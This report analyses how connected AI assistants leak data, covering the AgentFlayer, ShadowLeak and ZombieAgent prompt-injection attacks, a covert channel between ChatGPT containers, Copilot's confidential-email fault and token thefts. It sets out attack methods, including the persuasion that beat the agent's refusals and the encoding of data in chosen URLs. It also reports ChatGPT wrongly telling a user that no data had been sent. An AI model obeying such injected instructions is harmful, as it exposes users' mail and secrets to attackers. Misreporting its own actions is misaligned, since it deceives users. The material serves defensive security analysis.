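Suppose Maya wants ChatGPT to search her Gmail. She picks Gmail from ChatGPT's list of connectors, which OpenAI also calls apps, and her browser opens a Google page that names the app and lists the access it is requesting. If she agrees, Google issues OpenAI an access token for her mailbox. This procedure follows a standard called OAuth, which lets Maya grant access without giving OpenAI her Google password. From then on, OpenAI's servers present the token to Google whenever ChatGPT retrieves her mail. Those requests don't go through Maya's computer or her employer's network.

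Google can check that ChatGPT's token is valid and covers reading mail. It can't tell whether ChatGPT is searching the mailbox because the user asked or because of instructions in a stranger's email, since only OpenAI has the prompt.

The employer sees the least. If it uses Google Workspace, its logs can show that Maya gave ChatGPT access to her mail, and its network also records her connections to ChatGPT, but neither looks suspicious. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, points out that alerts for suspicious apps won't go off for a product as well known as ChatGPT, and that nearly every company already permits traffic to it.

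### AgentFlayer: a search the user didn't ask for

Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity presented AgentFlayer at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. The attack, as Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes it, had four stages:

1. The attacker hid instructions in a document, in tiny white type.
2. The victim uploaded the document to ChatGPT and asked for a summary.
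3. Instead of summarising it, ChatGPT searched the victim's connected Google Drive for API keys.
4. ChatGPT put the keys into the address of an image, and the victim's browser requested the image.

The planted instructions started a new search, so the attack could reach anything in the connected drive that ChatGPT could find. The keys in the demonstration came from a Drive account set up for the purpose, according to OODA Loop's *A Single Poisoned Document Could Leak Secret Data via ChatGPT*.

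The first attempt failed at the last stage because OpenAI by then checked each image's address before displaying it, and the check rejected the researchers' server. The image passed the check once they moved it to Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file storage service. Anyone can rent space there, and Microsoft gives customers a log of every request for their files, including any text added to the address, so the attacker needed only an ordinary picture in his own Azure account. Bard's permitted domain had the same weakness in 2023, because Google let customers run scripts on it.

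Zenity calls this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to click anything after uploading the file. Radware, the security company that reported ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, counts the upload itself as one click. Choosing and uploading a stranger's file is also a bigger step than asking ChatGPT about one's own mail.

The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that an attacker only had to share the document with the victim. That would be a considerably worse flaw than the one Zenity describes, in which the victim uploads the file. Zenity's account also suggests that a malicious employee could plant instructions in every document he can edit and wait for colleagues to upload one.

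### ShadowLeak: a request from OpenAI's servers

In Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode launched in February 2025, an agent reads sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. A user can let it search the web and read a connected Gmail account in the same task. *ShadowLeak* describes how a Radware team led by Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly used this combination to leak data in 2025.

The test inbox held a message from a personnel department with an employee's name and home address. The attacker sent a second email that looked like routine staff business but contained instructions to the agent, which the recipient might not be able to see. The user then asked Deep Research to search the day's emails for information about taking on a new employee. The agent read both messages and opened a URL on the attacker's server, with the employee's name and home address in the URL.

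When a user asks the assistant to go through a whole day's mail, it reads the attacker's email whatever the subject, so the attacker did not need to cover many subjects the way EchoLeak did.

Making the agent comply was harder. It refused to send personal data to an outside address, even when the researchers presented the request as the user's own. It also treated the attacker's address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers could read parts of the model's reasoning, which helped them see where each attempt had failed. The version that worked claimed official authority for the request and pressed the agent to keep trying. It also had the model disguise the personal details first, so the software that made the web request didn't recognise them as a name and address.

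Radware reports that this version succeeded every time in repeated tests but does not give the number of tests. Its accompanying advisory, *ShadowLeak* (2025), reports that a simple instruction with a plain address worked about half the time. That is hard to reconcile with the early failures in the longer account, unless the "simple" version already included some of the later refinements.

The user's request in the published example also helped the attacker, because asking the agent to read and check every source that could be relevant is close to inviting it to follow links in the mail. The advisory lists a request to summarise the day's emails as another possible trigger but gives no separate success rate for it.

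### Why nobody at the company could see it

The image requests in EchoLeak and AgentFlayer started on the employee's computer, where a content security policy could block them and the company's monitoring software could at least record them. In ShadowLeak, the agent put nothing in the answer and sent the data with its own tool for opening web pages, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

| Step in ShadowLeak | User's browser and employer's network | Google | OpenAI |
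|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for a report on the day's emails | Yes | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT fetches the emails | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent opens the attacker's address, with the data in it | No | No | Yes |
| User receives the report | Yes | No | Yes |

The table shows who could have observed each step. An employer that recorded every connection from its offices would have seen an employee asking ChatGPT a question and getting an answer. Blocking the attacker's domain on the company network would have made no difference, because nothing on that network contacted it. Google would have seen an authorised app fetching mail, which happens many times a day.

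Radware fairly describes the leak as "nearly impossible to detect by the impacted organization". OpenAI was much better placed to detect it, because its servers made the request and it could have searched its own records for the attacker's address. Radware doesn't report whether OpenAI did this, so the lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none.

The user also had little evidence of the leak. Deep Research normally shows the web pages it used, but Radware says nothing about the leak appeared on screen.

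OpenAI checked the addresses of images, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses that the agent itself could open. The agent's tool for opening addresses was more dangerous than image loading, because it could send data to any destination and left no trace on the user's computer.

Radware advises companies to strip hidden text from emails before an assistant reads them, but acknowledges that this does much less against an agent that an attacker has manipulated into acting on their behalf. Visible text can also manipulate a model. The company also recommends giving an assistant separate permissions for reading and acting. This would have stopped ShadowLeak, since an agent that can read the mailbox but can't open new addresses can't send anything out. But the separation would also defeat much of the purpose of connecting Gmail to Deep Research, which is to combine private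 mail with information from the web.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports for OpenAI, and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September. The fix took about seven weeks, compared with about five months for EchoLeak.

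### ZombieAgent: leaking by choosing

After ShadowLeak, which relied on adding stolen data to the attacker's web address, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses. ChatGPT could open an address exactly as supplied but would refuse to add anything to it, even when told to. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Babo got around this rule.

The attacker's email contained a set of complete web addresses and told ChatGPT which ones to open, and in what order, to represent the text it had found. ChatGPT opened the addresses without changing them. The attacker's server recorded the sequence of requests, and the attacker could work out the text from that.

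The rule failed because choosing among fixed addresses still conveys information. A choice between two addresses conveys one bit, and Microsoft had already described a leak of that size. A choice among *n* addresses conveys log₂ *n* bits, so one choice out of 32 conveys five. Four such choices can represent 32⁴ values, or just over a million, enough for any six-digit login code. Copying out a mailbox this way would be slow, but a password or a short name takes few requests.

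As in ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers made the requests, and the user only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. Radware got the same results with a file that the victim shared with ChatGPT.

Radware also found a way to make the attack last. OpenAI had partly anticipated this. ChatGPT couldn't use its long-term memory in a chat after it had used a connector, and it couldn't open an attacker's web address found in memory. But it could read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. A shared file could therefore plant a memory telling ChatGPT to look up a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in it. ChatGPT would then carry out the attacker's task before answering the user, in new chats as well as the current one. The memory contained no web address, so OpenAI's second rule did not apply. An attacker could presumably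 change the task by sending another email.

The researchers used the same access to alter a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice. The harm did not depend on leaking data, as in Microsoft's example of the planted supplier preference.

Radware also describes a version that spreads. ChatGPT leaks addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server sends the same hostile email to each of them. In the worm that Greshake and colleagues built in 2023, the assistant itself forwarded the hostile email. Here ChatGPT supplies only the addresses, and the attack continues only through recipients who have also connected a mailbox to ChatGPT. The addresses are still useful to an attacker because they belong to people who correspond with the first victim and may well work at the same company.

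Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and Bugcrowd reproduced it four days later. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, nearly 12 weeks after the report. Connectors moved from trial to general availability that month, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Radware (2026) announced the flaw on 8 January.

The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, reports that OpenAI now restricts the agent from opening links that come from emails, except well-known public ones. This rule is better than the previous one because it depends on where an address came from, regardless of whether anyone has changed it. It would block a set of addresses that an attacker had just made up for one email. Google's rule for Gemini is similar, and Rehberger's caveat about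 that rule, that small amounts of data may still get out, probably applies here too.

### A message board between accounts

Like Copilot, ChatGPT can write and run programs in a sandbox called a container. OpenAI isolates each container from the internet and from other users' containers. In 2026 the security company Check Point published two ways around that isolation.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a way to send data to the internet from the container where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked ordinary connections from the container, but programs in it could still look up the numeric address behind a website's name. The researchers hid data in the names they looked up.

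To demonstrate the problem, the researchers built a personal doctor as a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions and offer to others. When a user uploaded laboratory results, the researchers' server received the patient's name and ChatGPT's medical assessment. ChatGPT normally shows users what data a custom GPT is about to send to an outside service, and where, and asks for approval. It did not ask in this case because the model treated the container as unable to send anything out. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026.

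That attack took what the user had typed or uploaded. The second, which Check Point published on 8 September 2026, reached a connected Gmail account and needed no outside server. (ReLeak's route out of Copilot's code environment, found the same summer, did send data to one.)

Programs often rely on packages, which are pieces of software written by other people. Containers had no internet access, so OpenAI let them download packages from an internal service running JFrog Artifactory, which also lets users attach short notes to stored files. Containers belonging to different users couldn't contact one another, but all of them could reach this service. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* attributes the fault to the credentials in each container, which allowed programs to write notes as well as download packages.

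One user's container could therefore leave a note that another user's container could read. Check Point confirmed this with two accounts and transferred larger amounts of data by splitting them over several notes, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

The attack used the service as a hidden message board:

1. The attacker got an instruction into the victim's ChatGPT session, telling it to check the board.
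2. From his own ChatGPT account, the attacker left a command there.
3. The victim sent an ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it, and in the same turn it picked up the command, read the victim's Gmail and posted the emails to the board.
4. The attacker's session collected them.

The attack required the victim to bring the attacker's instruction into a ChatGPT session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways this could happen. The victim could paste in a prompt the attacker had written, continue a shared conversation that contained the instruction, or use a custom GPT with the instruction in its settings. The attacker could read the victim's mail only if the victim had also connected Gmail, and if not, would get only what was in the session itself.

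ShadowLeak required much less, since anyone can send an email. But pasting a stranger's prompt is not rare. Many websites and forums offer ready-made prompts for work, and a malicious one can look like a productivity tip.

ChatGPT is also supposed to follow pasted prompts and the settings of a custom GPT, so teaching a model to distrust emails and web pages would not help much against attacks that use them. It would not have helped against the prompt in Reprompt's link either. OpenAI's rules on web addresses did not apply, because ChatGPT moved the data without opening a web page.

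Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reports that a small label, "Talked to Gmail", appeared with the answer. This was the victim's only clue, and it appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail, too late to prevent the leak. Still, someone who had asked about an unrelated subject would have had reason to wonder about it.

OpenAI confirmed that it had withdrawn the internal service, and the channel no longer worked by the time Check Point finished its report. ChatGPT's containers presumably now get packages from another source, which the published accounts don't describe. If containers can only read from that source, they can't use it to pass data to one another.

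The flaw has no CVE number, and Security Arsenal knew of no real attacks that used it. Check Point demonstrated it only in ChatGPT but warns, plausibly, that other companies' assistants may have the same kind of shared service behind their isolated environments.

### OpenAI's view of prompt injection

In a statement quoted by eSecurity Planet, OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering on the web and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully solved". Google and Microsoft take the same position, and David C of the National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar one.

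ShadowLeak's email used a scammer's methods. It claimed authority, created urgency and warned of trouble if the agent didn't finish the job. The comparison with scams fits less well on scale. A scammer has to fool each person separately, and people who have heard of a trick may be harder to fool. An email that works on ChatGPT can work on it again in any number of mailboxes, as Radware's perfect score in testing suggests. But OpenAI can also change ChatGPT for every user at once, whereas nobody can make everyone warier of a scam at once.

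Prompt injection may have no complete solution, but that doesn't excuse every route by which data can leak. The package service and domain name lookups leaked data through ordinary isolation faults, which OpenAI could fix completely. Its record on the agent's web access is weaker. The first fix dealt with altered web addresses, and within weeks Radware had an attack that used unaltered ones.

eSecurity Planet recommends that users disconnect services they don't need and switch on ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app performs an action. If that includes reading mail, it should work well against Check Point's attack, since a user who has asked for help with a recipe will wonder why ChatGPT wants to open Gmail. It would have done little against ShadowLeak. The user there had asked for a report on the day's emails and would have approved the request to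 read them, and the data then left through the browsing tool, which had no need of Gmail's permission.

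## Failures with no attacker: Copilot's confidential-email fault and other cases

The flaws in Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT described so far all needed an attacker, even if that attacker was a researcher, but an assistant can also mishandle data without one. In February 2026 Microsoft told customers that Copilot Chat, the chat window of Microsoft 365 Copilot, was summarising confidential emails despite the rules they had set to keep those emails away from it. Microsoft confirmed that this was a malfunction.

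An assistant can also expose information while working as intended. Copilot may respect every permission and still show an employee a file her company never meant her to see, because somebody shared it too widely. This problem is known as oversharing.

### The rule that customers had set

Companies that use Microsoft 365 can put a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" on an email or document to control how software handles it. An administrator can write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that bars Copilot from processing anything with certain labels.

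The policy works on top of the user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, a company can use it to exclude some items that the user is allowed to open. Suppose Maya emails her company's lawyer about the harbour bid and labels the message "Confidential". She can still open it. If she asks Copilot about the bid, the search may find the message, but the software should withhold its text from the model. At most, the message appears among the sources cited with the answer.

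Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes Tony Redmond's test of this policy. He sent a message about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it "Confidential" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Redmond ran the test after Microsoft's repair had reached his organisation, so it shows how the policy should work but is not evidence about the fault.

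Policies of this kind had only recently begun to cover email. Microsoft (2025) announced in June 2025 that they would soon apply to labelled messages, with general release planned for August. Customers reported the failure about five months after the planned release.

### Alert CW1226324

Microsoft posted the alert, numbered CW1226324, on 3 February 2026. The company attributed the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

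The two affected folders hold the user's own writing, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that Sent Items presumably contains whole threads, including messages the user received. If Maya replied to the lawyer and quoted his advice, Copilot could have summarised the advice too.

The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* draws on a log of Microsoft's alerts. Together with Redmond's account and a later report by TechInformed, it gives this sequence:

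| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the problem |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues the alert and starts deploying a fix within three hours |
| 10 February | Microsoft reports that the fix is rolling out; about this time it moves the start of the problem back to 21 January |
| 18 February | Microsoft says it is contacting some of the affected users |
| 19 February | Microsoft is still monitoring the fix and expects to finish by its next update |
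| 20 February | Microsoft says the fix has reached most of the affected systems |
| 24 February | Date Microsoft had set for its next update |

The Stack reported that Microsoft believed on 19 February that it had fully repaired the fault, but in the update quoted in the article, Microsoft said only that it expected a full repair. Microsoft later told reporters that it had deployed a configuration update to business customers worldwide.

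Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* dates the staged fix from 10 February and suggests that Microsoft hurried only once the press took notice. The log contradicts that date and weakens the suggestion about the press, since work on a fix began on 3 February and the alert went largely unnoticed for another two weeks. The Stack attributes the lack of notice partly to Microsoft's bland description of Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages". Press attention may still have sped up the last part of the repair. Microsoft started on the fix in under three hours, but it had not reached every customer 17 days later.

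Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told TechInformed that a confidential label "doesn't always mean the AI will follow that instruction". That would be true of a warning placed in a prompt, which a model may or may not follow. A DLP policy is supposed to keep the text from reaching the model at all, but here a fault in the code let the emails through. This kind of deterministic control can still contain ordinary programming mistakes. Once Microsoft had corrected the code, though, the policy should have worked for every labelled email in those folders, whatever its wording.

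Redmond thinks Microsoft should have found the mistake before release, because confidential messages end up in Sent Items, an obvious folder to test. He says "a policy is a policy" even for drafts, though he accepts that they matter less because nobody else has received them.

### What Microsoft did not disclose

Microsoft did not disclose in its notices how many customers were affected, how many emails Copilot had processed or when the defect entered the software, according to TechInformed. Redmond called for a post-incident report to establish whether the defect had always been there or had come in with a later change.

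The Stack could not establish whether 21 January was the date of an update that broke the policy or only of the first complaints. If it was the date of the first complaints, the fault could be as old as the email rule, which would date it to the summer or autumn of 2025. The "28 days" in The Stack's headline is therefore a minimum.

The scale is just as uncertain. Microsoft mentions 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the fault mattered only where an employer had written a policy restricting what Copilot could process. Without one, according to Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations*, Copilot processes every document the user can open, whatever its classification. The fault therefore affected the most careful customers, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how many there were.

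Microsoft classed the alert as an advisory, and Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* notes that this class usually indicates a limited scope or impact. The classification is weak evidence of either, since Microsoft chose it and did not publish the figures behind it. Customers could not easily judge the scope or impact for themselves. Redmond's own organisation was listed in the alert as affected, but he had not noticed anything until a reader's comment drew his attention to it.

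Microsoft also did not answer The Stack's questions about whether Copilot had sent data out of any organisation or across boundaries within one. The fault as Microsoft described it gives no reason to think it had, because Copilot returned the user's emails to the same user. Still, Microsoft could easily have said no if it had checked.

### Permission to read and permission to process

In a statement to several publications, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It added that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but conceded that Copilot was designed to exclude protected content and had not done so.

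The first part holds up well. The emails belonged to the user and were in the user's own folders, and nobody has produced a case in which this fault let one employee read another's mail.

The claim that the policies remained intact is harder to accept. Customers' settings had not changed, but customers care whether those settings work, and by Microsoft's own account they did not stop Copilot from reading emails they were meant to exclude.

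Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, calls the defence true but irrelevant. He argues that the problem was that the customer had not authorised the software to process the content, and that the user's clearance was never in question.

Freestone is right on that narrow point, and Microsoft's documentation supports him. If labels governed only who may read an item, a policy that withholds a user's own email from her assistant would have no purpose. A company might want such a policy because a client has agreed to let its lawyers handle a document but not to let an AI system process it. Another reason is that a summary can spread further than the original, since an employee might paste it into a presentation that carries no label.

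The best reason is protection against attackers. Microsoft's guidance recommends these policies because a thief who takes over an employee's account could otherwise use Copilot to search for the most sensitive material. The policies also protect against hidden instructions in an email or document, because an injected prompt can't leak text that the software has withheld from the model. During the weeks of the fault, two folders lacked this protection, and Johann Rehberger's method of getting data out of Copilot through fonts still worked until 5 March. An attacker might have combined the two weaknesses, but it is uncertain whether the fault affected the kind of search that Rehberger's method used, and there is no report that anyone tried.

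None of this establishes that the fault harmed anyone. Freestone lists legal memos, business agreements and health records among the material Copilot processed, but gives no example of a particular email. He treats the exposure of health information as more than hypothetical because the UK's National Health Service had flagged the incident internally. The internal notice shows that the health service took the alert seriously, but not that Copilot summarised a patient's record.

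Freestone argues more broadly that the labels, the policies and the assistant all belong to one platform, so a single error disabled the protection and there was no second layer. He compares this to a bank whose vault door, alarm and cameras share a circuit breaker, but that overstates what broke. Permissions kept working, and Copilot did not open mail belonging to anyone but the user. He also writes that organisations found out when Microsoft told them, which seems inconsistent with his statement that customers reported the problem first.

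But Freestone has a point about independence. A customer who relies on Microsoft to run the mailbox, the assistant and the rule between them has few ways to notice when the rule stops working. He proposes a separate layer of control outside the AI platform that the assistant would have to go through before it touched sensitive data. He is chief strategy officer of Kiteworks, which sells such controls, and he doesn't explain how an outside product would get between Copilot and a mailbox when Microsoft runs both. That would be easier with an assistant that reaches the mail from outside, as ChatGPT does.

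### Items that the policy never covered

Even a DLP policy in perfect order leaves out a good deal. Microsoft's documentation lists the limits:

- The policy covers only emails sent on or after 1 January 2025, so a labelled message from 2024 is not protected.
- It doesn't cover calendar invitations.
- It covers stored files only in SharePoint and OneDrive.
- The software does not check files that a user uploads into a prompt for sensitive data.

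The policy covered only files stored in SharePoint or OneDrive because the software needed a file's address there to look up its label. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announces a change that lets the Office program itself supply the label, so that the policy also applies to files on an employee's computer.

These gaps can produce the same result as the fault. If Maya had written to the lawyer in December 2024, Copilot could summarise the email today even if every system were working correctly. Unlike the fault, though, Microsoft has published these limits, so an administrator can plan around them. An administrator who has only labelled everything "Confidential" and switched on a policy probably doesn't know about them. The omission of calendars is a particular problem, because meeting titles and descriptions can be as revealing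 as email, and Miggo's attack on Gemini targeted that kind of data.

A policy can also protect an item's contents while revealing that the item exists. Almost a year before the fault, Office365ITPros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) noted that sensitivity labels could stop Copilot from using the content of a protected file but not from finding a reference to it. The article expressed hope that the new DLP policy would solve this. Microsoft currently says the policy does so only in part, because excluded items can still appear in an answer's citations. This may not matter much for a file called "Harbour bid, final price", but some file titles are themselves confidential.

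### A fictional layoff and a real problem

In December 2026, a fictional sketch on TikTok brought the problem of oversharing to a wide audience. An employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her goals for the first quarter. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan around losing her job in February. No company's Copilot is known to have done this. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains that Kyler Cheatham, co-founder of a technology advisory firm, wrote and performed the sketch as a joke. People Matters' report on John's article opens with a warning that Copilot could expose planned layoffs and identifies the story as fiction only further down.

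As the joke implies, many employees have permission to see far more than anyone intended. John lists sites shared with the whole company, public links, and access granted to groups years ago and never reviewed. Microsoft names oversharing as one of the most common risks for companies introducing Copilot, and publishes a plan for fixing it.

Such mistakes did little damage while files were hard to find. Maya's account can open 9,600 files, one of which is a salary sheet. Checking them all at 30 seconds each would take her 80 hours, or two working weeks, and few people are curious enough to do that. Michael Bargury of Zenity, who presented the AgentFlayer attack on ChatGPT, told Fortune that companies had relied on this without quite realising it. Permission systems "were built for humans", he said, on the assumption that enough friction would deter the overly curious, "but agents don't get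 frustrated or tired".

Office software had search boxes long before it had assistants, so an employee who suspected layoffs could already have typed "restructuring" and found the file. With an assistant, she does not need to suspect anything. Brenda asked about her goals, and retrieval matched her question with a document she had no reason to think existed. Having to search for such files used to stop everyone except determined snoopers, who knew they were snooping and might hesitate. Now an employee can learn a secret by accident, and it would be hard to blame her for it.

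It is unclear how often this happens. Bargury told Fortune that Zenity had seen "many cases" in which agents revealed material information to employees who should not have had access, but he gave no number and named no company. Some of his cases may not involve Copilot's usual arrangement, since he also spoke of the access agents "provide to humans". For instance, an agent that runs with its builder's permissions could show a colleague files that the colleague's own account can't open, which would be a worse failure than oversharing.

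The available figures measure only the opportunity for such failures. According to Microsoft data cited by John, more than 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies use active agents built with simple, low-code tools. A company could presumably be counted with only a handful of agents, and the figure doesn't measure what those agents revealed or to whom. Zenity, which sells software that monitors agents, raised $125 million in August 2026.

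### Restricting access or watching for misuse

A company has three main ways to keep the restructuring file from Brenda, and they differ in what they leave exposed. It can correct the permissions so that neither she nor Copilot working on her behalf can open the file. It can use Restricted Content Discovery, a Microsoft setting that hides a whole SharePoint site from Copilot, but Brenda can still open the file herself. Or it can label the file and rely on a DLP policy, but the citation might still show her the title, which here reveals nearly everything.

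Correcting the permissions is the most thorough of these. It does not depend on Copilot's code handling labels correctly, so a fault like the one in February would not undo it. It also protects the file against a nosy colleague, a stolen account and an injected prompt. But it is laborious, and employees create new links every day.

Bargury doubts that companies can keep sensitive data out of agents' reach. According to People Matters, he compares trying to do so to "a game of Whac-a-Mole", because agents use people's computers and find data that nobody explicitly gave them. He recommends that companies assume agents will find sensitive data or misread what a user wants, and concentrate on detecting this and reacting quickly.

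Detection can't undo the disclosure in Brenda's case, because she has already read the news by the time an alert goes off. The disclosure is also hard to detect. Her account had permission to open the file, so the record of Copilot fetching it looks like thousands of others. A monitoring system could pick it out only if the company had identified the file as sensitive, and in that case the company could have restricted the file in the first place.

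Bargury could reply that mistakes in monitoring do less harm than mistakes in restrictions. A rule that wrongly blocks a file stops someone from working, so administrators keep such rules narrow. A false alarm takes an analyst only a few minutes, so a company can set alerts on files that are only probably sensitive. This is a fair argument for using monitoring alongside restrictions, which is what his phrase "defense in depth" would normally mean, but it doesn't support putting detection first when the harm is somebody reading a document. Detection suits agents that act over a longer period, such as one that starts opening hundreds of personnel files, since a quick reaction can still prevent most of the damage.

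The fault in Copilot Chat supports Bargury's argument better than the sketch does. Customers had correctly set up the right restriction, and it failed without any visible sign. At least 13 days passed between the first reports and Microsoft's alert, and Redmond's organisation was among those that had not noticed. The check that would have caught the fault needs no special software. An administrator can put a labelled message about an invented project in each mail folder, as Redmond did with one message, and ask Copilot about the project after every update.

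## Thefts that took place: stolen access tokens and a malicious email add-on

In 2025 and 2026, attackers took real data through AI products that companies or their employees had connected to mail, files and customer records. Two of the three best-documented cases began with stolen access tokens, like the one Google issued when Maya connected ChatGPT to her Gmail. In the third, the developer of an email add-on changed its code so that it sent him a copy of every message. None of the three involved instructions hidden in an email or a document. The evidence is strong for the token thefts and weaker for the add-on.

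### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, a chatbot owned by the sales software maker Salesloft, talks to visitors on companies' websites. Unlike office assistants such as Copilot, it does not search employees' files. But companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, and some also connected staff mailboxes. Drift held an access token for each connection.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins and that Salesloft had hired. The theft had three stages:

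1. Between March and June 2025 the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code. He downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs.
2. He got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud service and took the tokens for customers' connections.
3. He used the tokens to read customers' data in the services they had connected.

Mandiant finished its work on 30 September and added that the attacker had used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to search for passwords and keys, but it did not say how the attacker got those tokens. Earlier that month, CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* had criticised Salesloft for not explaining how the attacker entered GitHub and the Amazon systems, or why it kept the tokens there. Mandiant's final summary leaves most of these questions unanswered.

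FINRA, the US regulator for stockbrokers, gave its member firms a different account in a *Cybersecurity Alert*. The alert says investigators believe the attacker obtained the tokens through earlier phishing. Mandiant's account is better evidence because its staff examined the systems. Phishing could still explain how the attacker first got into GitHub, but neither Salesloft nor Mandiant has said so.

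| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 to 18 August | The attacker exports data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The attacker reads mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
| 26 August | Google publishes its first report |
| 28 August | Google reports that the attacker also had tokens for mailboxes |
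| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns, at first without some of its connections |

### What the attacker took

A service doesn't ask for a second login step when it receives a token, because the user already logged in to approve the connection. The attacker could therefore query each company's Salesforce account as if the requests came from Drift. According to Google's report on the thefts, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), he exported large volumes of data, including records of users, sales opportunities and customer support cases. He then searched the data for passwords, Amazon keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google concluded that he mainly wanted credentials for breaking into other systems.

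The most detailed account from a victim is by Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and, over the next two days, listed the types of record it held, counted them and checked how many requests Salesforce would accept. After nearly 48 hours of inactivity, the attacker returned on 17 August, copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds, and deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed the sequence from the remaining logs.

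Cloudflare's customers, who may never have heard of Drift, sometimes paste a password or key into a support request, although Cloudflare doesn't ask for them. Cloudflare searched the stolen text for strings that looked like its own keys and found 104. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. The stolen text probably contained more credentials than that, since customers may also have pasted in keys for other services.

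The loss of email was much smaller. Google says the attacker used tokens from a feature called Drift Email to read email in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker could reach only accounts specifically connected to Drift, not a company's other mailboxes. Google does not give the exact number of accounts or say what the messages contained.

Salesloft at first told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the theft did not affect them. Google's finding about the mailboxes showed this was wrong. Google cancelled the Drift Email tokens only after that finding, about eight days after the Salesforce tokens had stopped working. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the attacker also took tokens for Slack, Microsoft Azure, OpenAI and many other services. FINRA says the attacker used some of them to get into Slack. Google's report confirms only the access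 to Salesforce and Google Workspace.

### How many victims, and who did it

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. FINRA's alert omits "potentially" and states that the breach "impacted" more than 700, without giving new evidence. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). Cloudflare, which had compared its findings with Google's, wrote of hundreds of victims. The true number is therefore probably in the hundreds, but nobody has published a list that would confirm this.

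The largest claim came from the extortion group ShinyHunters, which said it had taken 1.5 billion records from 760 companies, according to TechRadar. The group also said it had found Drift's tokens by scanning Salesloft's code, whereas Mandiant traced them to the Amazon systems. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate, and no investigator has confirmed the number of records.

Google attributes the thefts to an attacker it tracks as UNC6395, which Cloudflare calls GRUB1. Neither label identifies a person or a known gang. Google had linked a separate series of Salesforce thefts, in which callers posed as IT support staff, to UNC6040, a group that claimed to be ShinyHunters. The FBI also treats the two campaigns as separate because the attackers got in by different methods. According to Dataconomy, a Google spokesperson said there was no compelling evidence connecting them. ShinyHunters may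 still have carried out the Drift thefts, but the main evidence for that is its own claim.

### postmark-mcp, September 2025

An assistant needs a tool to send email. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting such tools, and the program that provides them is called an MCP server. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* describes MCP servers as connecting language models and agents to other services and data. To send an email, the model writes a command with the recipient, subject and text, the MCP server passes it to a mail service, and the model receives confirmation that the email was sent.

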